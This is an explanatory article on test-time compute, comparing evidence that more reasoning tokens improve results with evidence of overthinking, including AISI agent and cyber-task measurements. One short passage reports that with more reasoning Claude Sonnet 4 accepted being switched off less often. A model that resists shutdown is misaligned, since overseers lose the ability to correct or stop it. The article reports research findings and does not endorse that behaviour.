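# Test-time compute and token efficiency: does spending fewer tokens cost performance?

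## Tokens, test-time compute and what "fewer tokens" can mean

Test-time compute is the computation a language model performs when people use it, rather than during training. A model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. It does roughly the same amount of work for each token it writes, so engineers usually measure test-time compute by counting tokens. Many current models write thousands of tokens on a hard problem before showing the user an answer. Users pay for these tokens and wait for them, so it is useful to know whether a model could do as well with fewer. Token efficiency usually means how few tokens a model needs to reach a given level of performance.

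### How a model spends tokens

A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters or three-quarters of a word per token, so 100 tokens are about 75 words. "Red" and "red" can be different tokens, and two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

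To write one token, the model takes in all the text so far, passes it through a stack of layers, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. As Alomrani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning on a Budget*, the number of layers is typically the same however hard the task is, so the model can't work longer on a single difficult token. But it can write other tokens first, and these can serve as working notes because each new token depends on all the text before it.

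Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model writes to work through a problem before its visible answer or action. Asked what day of the week 1 March 2030 will be, a model may count forward from a date it knows, allow for leap years, and check the result by another route before answering "Friday", the only word the user sees. OpenAI, whose service hides the reasoning text, tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. It bills these tokens at the same rate as the visible answer.

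Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for one of the strongest public models of late 2026. If the model writes 20,000 reasoning tokens and then a 500-token answer, the output costs 82 cents, including 2 cents for the answer the user reads. Reasoning also delays the answer, because the model writes its tokens one after another. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a speed of 52.8 tokens per second for a sister model, Claude Opus 5. At that speed, 20,000 reasoning tokens delay the start of the answer by a little over six minutes.

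### One long attempt or several

A model can use extra tokens on one longer attempt at a problem or on several separate attempts. In serial spending (many papers say "sequential"), the model works on a single attempt and uses the extra tokens to extend or revise it. In parallel spending, the model finishes several attempts independently, and a rule turns them into a single answer. The rule might be a majority vote, a set of tests that candidate programs must pass, or a further call in which a model judges the candidates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines serial and parallel spending similarly. In some hybrid methods, software scores half-finished attempts and continues only the promising ones.

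Serial reasoning can build on intermediate results, but if the model misreads the problem early on, it has to correct the error later in the same attempt. Parallel attempts start independently and can run at the same time, so eight attempts use about eight times the tokens of one but take only as long as the slowest. One answer must then be chosen, and this step can fail even when one of the candidates is right. Most of the debate about long reasoning concerns serial token use, and "fewer tokens" will usually mean a shorter single attempt.

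### Budgets and effort settings

A token budget is a cap on the tokens a model may use for one call or one whole task. The software stops the model when it reaches the limit, even if the work is unfinished. If that happens during the reasoning, the user pays for the tokens but gets no visible answer. OpenAI advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens for this reason. Researchers who control the model's text directly can use a gentler cap. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method that inserts the end-of-reasoning marker, which prompts the model to give its best answer so far. The same method can impose a minimum by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait" so that the model continues.

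Users request more or less reasoning by choosing an effort level, and developers train the model to respond to that choice. OpenAI's levels run from none through low, medium and high to max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, a Claude model still writes more on a hard problem than on an easy one, but less than it would at high effort. The amount of thinking at a given level also varies between models. Anthropic warns that it differs between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

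*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 131,072 tokens for a single attempt at a mathematics problem, and two or four times as many for its more elaborate methods. The paper notes that these are maximums and also reports the tokens and dollars actually spent. Without those figures, readers couldn't tell whether a model with a budget of 131,072 tokens wrote all of them or only 3,000.

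### Measuring performance against tokens

Mean accuracy is the simplest measure. It is the share of attempts that succeed on each task, averaged over all the tasks in a set. The model may attempt each task once or several times. The average is the success rate that a user who asks once can expect.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then for that task

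pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the figure for the whole set is the average of this over tasks. In practice nobody knows p, so researchers make a larger number of attempts, N, count the correct ones, c, and compute the chance that k attempts drawn from the N include at least one of the c. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@3 comes to 53%.

Two models with the same mean accuracy can have very different pass@k scores. For example, two models both have a mean accuracy of 50% if one solves every task half the time and the other always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. With four attempts, the first model reaches a pass@4 of about 94%, while the second stays at 50%.

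A high pass@k is also of little use to a user who cannot tell which attempt is correct. Yang and colleagues split the chance of returning a correct answer into two factors: the share of tasks on which at least one candidate is correct, and the share of those on which the selection rule picks a correct one. If the factors are 90% and 80%, the user receives a correct answer 72% of the time. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts and therefore succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

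An accuracy–token curve plots a model's performance on a set of tasks against the number of tokens it uses. To draw one, researchers usually run the model at each effort level and plot its mean accuracy against its average token use. The slope between two points is the accuracy gained per extra token. Where the curve flattens or falls, the model is overthinking, meaning that it reasons past the point where reasoning helps, which wastes tokens and sometimes lowers accuracy. Hariri and colleagues use "scaling" to mean only that performance varies with the budget, so the curve need not rise. The curve will also be flat if the tasks are all trivial or all hopeless for the model, even if reasoning helps it on other tasks.

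### The common belief

The common belief, in its simple form, is that a model that writes more always does better, so a model that writes less must do worse. Developers encourage this belief in their manuals. OpenAI tells customers that at higher effort the model thinks more completely and gives better responses. Anthropic describes low effort as saving many tokens with "some capability reduction", though it also advises users of Fable 5.2 to measure whether the top settings help before paying for them. Critics treat the belief as the default view they have to argue against. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) ends by urging researchers to move beyond the "simplistic assumption that more computation inherently improves performance".

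Outside research, a cruder version called "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, became a corporate fashion in the spring of 2026. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta ran an internal competition over token use. By summer the high costs had become clear. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then set limits, according to *Goodbye to tokenmaxxing and hello to token efficiency* (The Straits Times, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon employees had been running AI simply to climb a usage leaderboard, and that a senior vice-president asked them to stop using AI for its own sake.

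The episode shows how widely people equated tokens with results. It is weak evidence on whether they were right, because tokenmaxxing was mostly about how many tasks a company gave to AI. An employee who gives a bot a pointless task wastes all the tokens it uses, even if each token slightly improves the output.

### Three comparisons under one phrase

The question of whether using fewer tokens reduces performance combines at least three questions, and people often cite evidence about one as an answer to another.

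"Fewer tokens" can refer to a comparison between settings, attempts or models. Comparing settings means running the same model on the same tasks at low and high effort. Comparing attempts means keeping the model and setting fixed and looking at which attempts happen to be short or long. Their lengths differ because the problems differ, or because of random variation between attempts at the same problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) separates these two comparisons, using a "controlled" set-up that asks the model for more or less reasoning and a "natural" one that lets the model determine the length. Comparing models means comparing one model with another that uses more tokens.

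The figures below are invented. Models A and B attempt the same 100 problems, half of them easy and half hard.

| What differs | More tokens | Fewer tokens | Accuracy with fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setting: A at high or low effort | 10,000 tokens, 75% | 3,000 tokens, 66% | 9 points lower |
| The attempt: A at high effort, its longer or shorter half | 16,000 tokens, 55% | 4,000 tokens, 95% | 40 points higher |
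| The model: A or B, both at high effort | 10,000 tokens, 75% | 3,000 tokens, 75% | the same |

All three rows can be true at once. Model A's short attempts do so well because they are its attempts at the easy problems, so their success doesn't show that stopping the long attempts at 4,000 tokens would raise those to 95%. The row for settings shows the opposite pattern, with A losing nine points when the user turns the effort down.

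Model B's lower token use also doesn't show that extra tokens are useless. B might reach 85% if it wrote 10,000 tokens, and its curve would then rise as the common belief predicts, only from a better starting point. Claims about new models often mix comparisons between models with comparisons between effort settings. Anthropic writes that the lower effort settings on Claude Fable 5 often beat the xhigh setting on its earlier models. That is useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but because both the model and the setting change, it doesn't show how much performance an older model would lose at a lower effort setting.

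Token counts are also a poor unit for comparing different models. OpenAI warns that a lower price per token may not make a task cheaper, because models split text into tokens differently and write different amounts of text. Yang and colleagues make such comparisons in dollars and include the cost of every call, even those that only select or criticise an answer.

### Agents

An agent is a model that works in a cycle: it reasons, uses a tool such as a web search or a command line, and reads the result, repeating this until it stops. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, decides what the model sees and runs the cycle. Anthropic notes that a test of an agent is therefore always a test of the model and harness together. The full record of a run, including its reasoning, actions and results, is the trajectory. The context is all the text the model receives at one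 step. It usually includes the earlier steps, so the model can process the same text many times in a run. When the context grows too long, the harness may replace older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* explains that at higher effort, Claude makes more tool calls and checks more of its work, as well as thinking for longer. An agent that used half the tokens may have reasoned more briefly at every step, or it may have skipped a check that would have caught a mistake, and we can't tell which from the token count alone.

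## The case that more tokens buy better results

### Why writing adds computing power

A model handles work that splits into parallel parts well, because each layer can combine information from the whole text at once. But the fixed number of layers behind each token limits work in which each step needs the result of the one before. A model with 60 layers can carry out only about 60 such steps before it has to produce a token. Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit, because each new token starts again at the first layer with the earlier results among its inputs.

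Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a precise version of this for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates (AND, OR, NOT) can compute. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate, which the model computes by looking up the gate's inputs and applying its operation. Without intermediate tokens, a similar transformer can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Such circuits can't determine whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

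Li and colleagues' experiments fit the theorem. They trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects. Transformers that answered at once got about 20% right, no better than guessing among five options. Even shallow transformers solved the task well if they wrote out the arrangement after each step. Another group received the same intermediate results as training targets but couldn't write them down before answering, and they failed too, so richer training data doesn't explain the difference.

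The tokens also need meaningful content. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model printed only dots, as many as a worked solution would have needed, and did no better than when it answered directly.

The number of steps a model needs depends on the problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the known results for an input of n tokens. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, so that an input a thousand times longer allows about ten more steps, the model gains little or nothing. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that if the number grows in proportion to n, the model can handle every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory while reading through the input. If it grows as a power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial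 time, the usual definition of a tractable problem.

Some problems also require a minimum number of reasoning steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, for certain problems, the number of steps an idealised transformer needs grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists multiplication and finding a median among these problems. No training method could get that transformer below the minimum. Real transformers are less restricted, though, because they can blend information from many positions, while the idealised one picks out a single position. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such theorems to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge. The theorems also give no reason to write more steps than a problem needs.

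### More attempts and the first results

A model can also use extra tokens to make more attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, that chance is 40% with 10 attempts, 90% with 45 and 99% with 90. At p = 1%, reaching 90% takes 230 attempts, and at p = 0 more attempts don't help.

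The idea that test-time compute could raise performance predictably became prominent in 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the reasoning model o1 and showed that its accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose smoothly with the logarithm of test-time compute. Repeated attempts raised accuracy further, from 74% with one attempt per problem to 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts and 93% when a trained scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts. A version trained for programming scored 213 points in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000 submissions per problem.

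A month earlier, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, had studied how best to use a fixed amount of test-time compute. They gave PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, 500 high-school competition problems. In one method, the model repeatedly revised its own answer. In another, a second model scored each step to guide a search among partial solutions. Easy problems gained most from revision alone, and hard ones from a mixture of revision and fresh attempts. By matching the method to the difficulty, Snell and colleagues could beat the standard approach of sampling many answers and keeping the best, with as little as a quarter of the compute. That comparison left out the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

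They also found that no method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems. On easy problems, heavier search lowered accuracy, probably because it turned up solutions that the scoring model overrated. The revising model changed about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the researchers added a rule that picked the best answer from the whole sequence.

### The AI Security Institute's measurements

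The broadest evidence on agents comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026.

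Each model worked as an agent at high reasoning effort and made five runs per task in each condition. In the feedback condition, the software reported whether each submission was correct and ended the run at the first success. In the no-feedback condition, the software only acknowledged each submission, and the run continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers, though a safeguard ended runs that kept repeating the same answer. The cybersecurity runs all had feedback.

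The caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. The harness compacted the context when it passed 130,000 tokens. An agent that rereads a context of that size at every step uses 10 million tokens in fewer than 80 steps.

For each of the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the budget other evaluators typically allow with the score at their own cap. The gains below are averaged over models and both conditions. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

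| Benchmark | Tasks | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.03 |

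The two large gains are uncertain because the paper reports margins of about ±11 and ±10 points for them, and its FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems. The HealthBench result is clearer. All six models had stopped improving within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens, and 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing.

AISI's companion post, *More compute, more capability*, reports gains that look larger, about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. These seem to be relative gains, since FrontierMath's rise of 11.7 points, from about 51% to 62.5%, is a relative gain of 23%. The paper has no matching figure for software, but if the 25% is also relative, the average there rose by about 13 points, from roughly 53% to 66%. Much of that rise must have come within the budgets that evaluators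 already allow, since the table shows so little improvement beyond them.

Large budgets mattered most in cybersecurity. In AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, an agent must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the full set were still improving at 50 million. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

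Newer models generally gained more from a large token budget. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. A low cap therefore understates progress. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. This gain grew clearly with release date on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but barely or not at all on the other three benchmarks they compared.

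### Each doubling adds about the same

AISI sums up its cyber results in a rule: each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If S(N) is the success rate with N tokens, and b is the gain per doubling, then

S(N) = S(N₀) + b × log₂(N / N₀).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Those budgets are 4.6 doublings apart, so b is about 5.4 points per doubling. Raising the budget from 50 to 100 million tokens therefore adds the same 5.4 points as raising it from 2 to 4 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens. To reach 60%, the model would need another 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. AISI paid about $10 for an average run at the 50-million cap. If the cost grew in proportion to the budget, a run at 2.4 billion would cost nearly $480.

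A curve of this shape appears when the tasks in a benchmark differ widely in how many tokens they need. Suppose that as many tasks need between 2 and 4 million tokens as need between 20 and 40 million. Each doubling of the token budget then lets the model solve the same additional share of the benchmark. The slope therefore depends on both the model and the choice of tasks, which may partly explain why the gains per doubling in the table differ by a factor of 100.

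The rule can't hold forever, because a success rate can't pass 100%. *EdgeBench* (2026) fits agents' progress with an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, which rises slowly at first, then almost linearly, then levels off at a ceiling. However, it measures the time an agent spends interacting with its task, not tokens.

The extra successes from a larger budget may also not be worth their cost. AISI and the security company Irregular calculated the cost per success on difficult cyber tasks by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. As the token budget grew, the cost per success fell at first, because small budgets produced hardly any successes, and then rose. AISI attributes the rise to extra tokens going increasingly to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem at all.

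### Longer tasks need more tokens

If long tasks need more tokens than short ones, a tight budget will rule them out however well the model works. AISI tested this on 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an independent evaluator. For each task it took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared the token count with the time a skilled human would need. The relation was roughly a power law,

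tokens = c × (human time)^α,

with α between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens. Using the cheapest run matters here, because it removes much of the waste that would inflate an average.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These rise much faster than the fitted law. With an exponent of 1.0 or less, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the round figures imply about 1,000 times as many. The exponent is the better guide, though AISI has yet to publish the full analysis and reports wide variation around the trend.

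The relation supports the claim that today's agents need a minimum number of tokens to complete long tasks. It compares different tasks, so it doesn't show that a model would do better on any one task by using more tokens. The minimum can also fall as models improve. On four of the six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, newer models used fewer output tokens than older ones on the tasks they could solve.

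### Trading training compute for test-time compute

If more tokens improve performance, a developer might train a smaller model and have it generate more tokens per answer. Snell and colleagues found that, with total computation held equal, their small model with extra test-time compute could beat a model about 14 times larger on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems, the larger model did better. The better choice also depends on how much the model is used, because training uses compute once, while the extra tokens use it on every question.

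Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used published benchmark results to estimate how much extra test-time compute makes up for less training compute. He estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much test-time compute (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to match performance. His own figures give a lower ratio. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many (1.16 orders of magnitude more). Both ratios fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that he cites from an earlier analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson. He also counts tokens rather than computation, which probably overstates the extra compute needed, since a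 model trained with less compute is often smaller and does less work per token.

In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. The budget at which scores peaked has generally grown over time. But he found no consistent rise in the gain per token, which fits the mixed results across AISI's benchmarks.

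### What the rising curves measure

The AISI curves can level off but can't fall, because McFadyen and colleagues count a run as a success from its first correct submission onward, whatever the model does next. (For HealthBench, which awards partial marks, they use the run's highest score.) If an agent submits the right answer after 2 million tokens and replaces it with a wrong one after 5 million, the run still counts as a success at 10 million. The curves therefore show what a model can reach within a budget, which is what an evaluator of dangerous abilities needs to know, but not that a user receives a better answer at the end of a long run than at the end of a short one.

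The no-feedback runs come closer to answering that question, because the model has to judge its own work. Larger budgets still raised scores by 11.4 points on FrontierMath, compared with 11.9 with feedback, and by 1.3 points on TerminalBench, compared with 1.2. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain fell from 15.5 points with feedback to 8.3 without it. But even in these runs, the scoring software had the right answer and gave credit for any correct submission, even one the model had since abandoned.

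When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in the no-feedback runs, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it. A small pilot suggests that another model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions, though this would use more tokens.

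On HealthBench, taking the best of several submissions added about 14 points, although larger token budgets added almost nothing. A language model graded the answers, and its scores often differed widely from those of two stronger graders. McFadyen and colleagues found no bias in either direction and concluded that the errors cancel out. Such errors do cancel out in an average, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so part of the 14-point gain may be luck.

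The curves also come from runs with large token caps. The score at 1 million tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by that point, although the agent could continue to 10 million or more. An agent that had to finish within 1 million might plan differently and do better, so the drop at the left of each curve may overstate how much a small budget lowers the score.

One result favours single long runs over several short ones on some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. This rule favours the short runs, because in practice a user would have to work out which one was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, they gained less than 3 points even at the largest budget, and the single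 run was ahead at most smaller budgets. Three of the newer models did better on FrontierMath with one long run even at the largest budget. This fits the theory of serial computation, which predicts that long runs do better on tasks in which each step builds on the last.

The advantage may not last as runs grow longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked how agents' solutions to open-ended tasks improved as the agents used more tokens. The agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly. Eventually, independent attempts gave better results for the same number of tokens. Human contestants improved at an increasing rate.

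## The case that extra tokens are often useless or harmful

AISI's curves can't fall, because a run keeps its credit once it has submitted a correct answer. Critics of long reasoning study what the model writes after it has reached the right answer. They argue that these extra tokens can leave the answer unchanged, which makes an accuracy–token curve flat, or lead the model to a wrong answer, which makes the curve fall. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "verbose" overthinking and the second "harmful" overthinking. Cutting either kind saves money, and cutting the harmful kind also improves results.

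### What models write after they have the answer

The best-known evidence of wasted tokens is in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024). The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 901 tokens when asked for the sum of 2 and 3, although it had the answer after 39. It then reached 5 another twelve times by counting objects, subtracting, and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

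Chen and colleagues then tested QwQ and another early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of mathematics problems, from primary-school sums to high-school competitions. They used another model to split each response into "solutions", each stating an answer. Most responses contained two to four solutions. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time and generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. The second solution often just rechecked the first by the same method. Both models wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. QwQ averaged 3.7 on the easiest competition problems and 3.0 on the hardest.

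The extra text helped more on harder problems. On the primary-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.1% with 845 tokens per response, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an ordinary model that writes a single solution, scored 96.3% with 213. On the competition problems, the scores were 96.4% with 2,704 tokens and 86.8% with 593. DeepSeek-R1 thus used roughly four times as many tokens and scored less than one point higher on the easy set and almost ten points higher on the hard one, though the two models also differ in other ways. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) reports a similar contrast for Claude Sonnet 4, which answered 97.4% of simple questions correctly without reasoning tokens but only 32.1% of a harder set.

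Chen and colleagues can identify wasted tokens because the answer key shows them that the first solution was right, but the model doesn't have the key. In up to 8% of the cases they counted, a later solution was the first correct one, and a model that always stopped after one solution would have gotten those wrong. Some checking is therefore worth the extra tokens, even if most checks find nothing, though it is hard to justify thirteen solutions to a problem as simple as 2 + 3.

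Newer open models still generate much of their reasoning after their accuracy has peaked. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on mathematics, science and programming. It estimated accuracy at successive points in the reasoning by repeatedly asking the model for an answer at each one. Depending on the model, 41% to 74% of the reasoning came after accuracy peaked, and final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged. The losses are probably somewhat overstated, because the peak of a noisy curve tends to be partly luck.

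### Shorter attempts at the same question

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, found that a model's shorter attempts at a question are usually more accurate than its longer ones. They ran four open models 20 times on each question and compared the shortest attempt, a random one and the longest. The table gives the average accuracy and number of reasoning tokens for each on three mathematics competitions.

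| Model | Shortest attempt | Random attempt | Longest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4%, 7,083 tokens | 47.7%, 12,270 tokens | 28.9%, 19,098 tokens |
| R1-32B | 60.0%, 5,791 tokens | 55.5%, 11,218 tokens | 37.8%, 19,233 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1%, 10,109 tokens | 68.9%, 14,685 tokens | 56.7%, 21,867 tokens |
| R1-670B | 83.3%, 12,750 tokens | 78.2%, 18,954 tokens | 58.9%, 24,615 tokens |

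For three of the four models, the longest attempt did far worse than a random one, while the shortest did only 2 to 5 points better. So an unusually long attempt is a stronger sign of failure than an unusually short one is of success. The shortest attempts sometimes did worse than random ones, as on one of the three competitions, where QwQ scored 66.7% with its shortest attempts and 72.3% with random ones.

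Hassid and colleagues turned this finding into a method called short-m@k, which starts k attempts at once, stops them all as soon as m have finished reasoning, and takes a majority vote among those m. With m = 3, it beat a vote among all k attempts at every token budget they tried on the mathematics questions, and it was up to a third faster. With m = 1, it did well on small budgets, but the full vote did better on larger ones for three of the four models.

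The method saves tokens only in comparison with voting, because the abandoned attempts also use tokens. Running 20 attempts by LN-Super-49B until the shortest one finishes takes about 20 × 7,083, or 142,000 tokens. Letting all 20 finish would take about 245,000, but a single attempt takes only 12,270. A user who switches from one attempt to this method gets better answers but uses more than eleven times as many tokens.

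Shortness was a less useful sign of correctness on hard questions. Hassid and colleagues split the questions into thirds by each model's success rate. On the easiest third of the mathematics questions, R1-32B's correct attempts averaged 4,900 tokens and its incorrect ones 13,700. On the hardest third, the averages were 14,400 and 15,800. On the hardest third of the GPQA Diamond science questions, correct attempts were at least as long as incorrect ones for all four models.

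Hassid and colleagues compare attempts at the same question, so their result can't be explained by some questions being harder than others. Simpler plots of accuracy against length don't rule this out. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily with length across 960 attempts by a small Nemotron model, but those attempts covered 30 problems of varying difficulty, and the longer ones may have been at harder problems. Even on a single question, though, a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

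A training experiment by Hassid and colleagues tests the effect of length more directly. They trained three copies of Qwen-2.5-32B on the same 1,000 questions, each with ten worked solutions to choose from. One copy was trained on the shortest solution to each question, one on the longest and one on a random choice. The copy trained on the shortest solutions scored 57.9% on the mathematics competitions, against 56.3% for random solutions and 56.0% for the longest. It also used 5.8% fewer tokens than the copy trained on random solutions. The differences favor shorter solutions but are small.

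### Tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy

To show that extra tokens do harm, researchers have to make the same model reason more on the same task and find that it does worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* tried this with three models from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and three open ones. In the controlled set-up, the researchers gave Claude and the open models a token budget in the prompt and told them they must use all of it, and ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort. In the natural set-up, they ranked five attempts at each question by length.

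The researchers built most of the tasks themselves. One group of prompts imitates famous puzzles. In one of these prompts, the model reads that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and must calculate how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, because the text mentions only "a room". Models often treated this as the birthday paradox and started the usual probability calculation.

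The main counting task is just as easy. The model reads that the user has, for example, an apple and an orange, along with as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code, and must count the fruits. The answer is always 2. In a third task, the model predicts a student's grade from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. The fourth consists of logic puzzles in which the model uses a list of clues to work out who has which property.

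| Task | When told to reason more | Longer attempts compared with shorter ones |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | All three Claude models got worse; o4-mini, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved | The Claude models, o4-mini and all the open models did worse |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | All three Claude models got worse; all three OpenAI models improved | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 did worse |
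| Predicting grades, without examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 got worse; Qwen3-32B improved | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini did worse |
| Logic puzzles | All three Claude models and o3-mini improved | All nine models did worse |

Models not listed in a table cell showed no clear trend. In the controlled set-up, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90% on counting questions with irrelevant mathematics, and to about 80% on those with irrelevant code. The steepest fall was in the natural set-up, where DeepSeek R1's accuracy on prompts with five distractions dropped from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest.

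The two set-ups need separate columns because they can give opposite results. On the logic puzzles, four models did better when the prompt demanded more reasoning, but among their own attempts, the longer ones did worse. For those models, the poor results of long attempts don't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

More reasoning also changed how some models answered questions about being switched off. The share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3.

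*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested prompts that ask for brief responses, using problems on which large models had scored 40.2% and small models 84.4%. With these prompts, the large models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1. Asking for a direct answer with no reasoning lowered accuracy for both. This is good evidence that verbosity caused some of the large models' errors on these problems. But the problems were selected because large models do badly on them, and the responses were only about ten steps long, so the result is weak evidence about typical problems or about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

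### How extra reasoning leads to a wrong answer

The simplest explanation is that irrelevant details distract the models. In the counting tasks, models typically considered these details, then the simple answer, and then the details again. They tried to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible on most problems, and a long budget let them do it. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions better but were more easily misled when a question resembled a familiar puzzle. On the imitation paradoxes, o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant text, apparently because the text made the puzzle harder to recognise.

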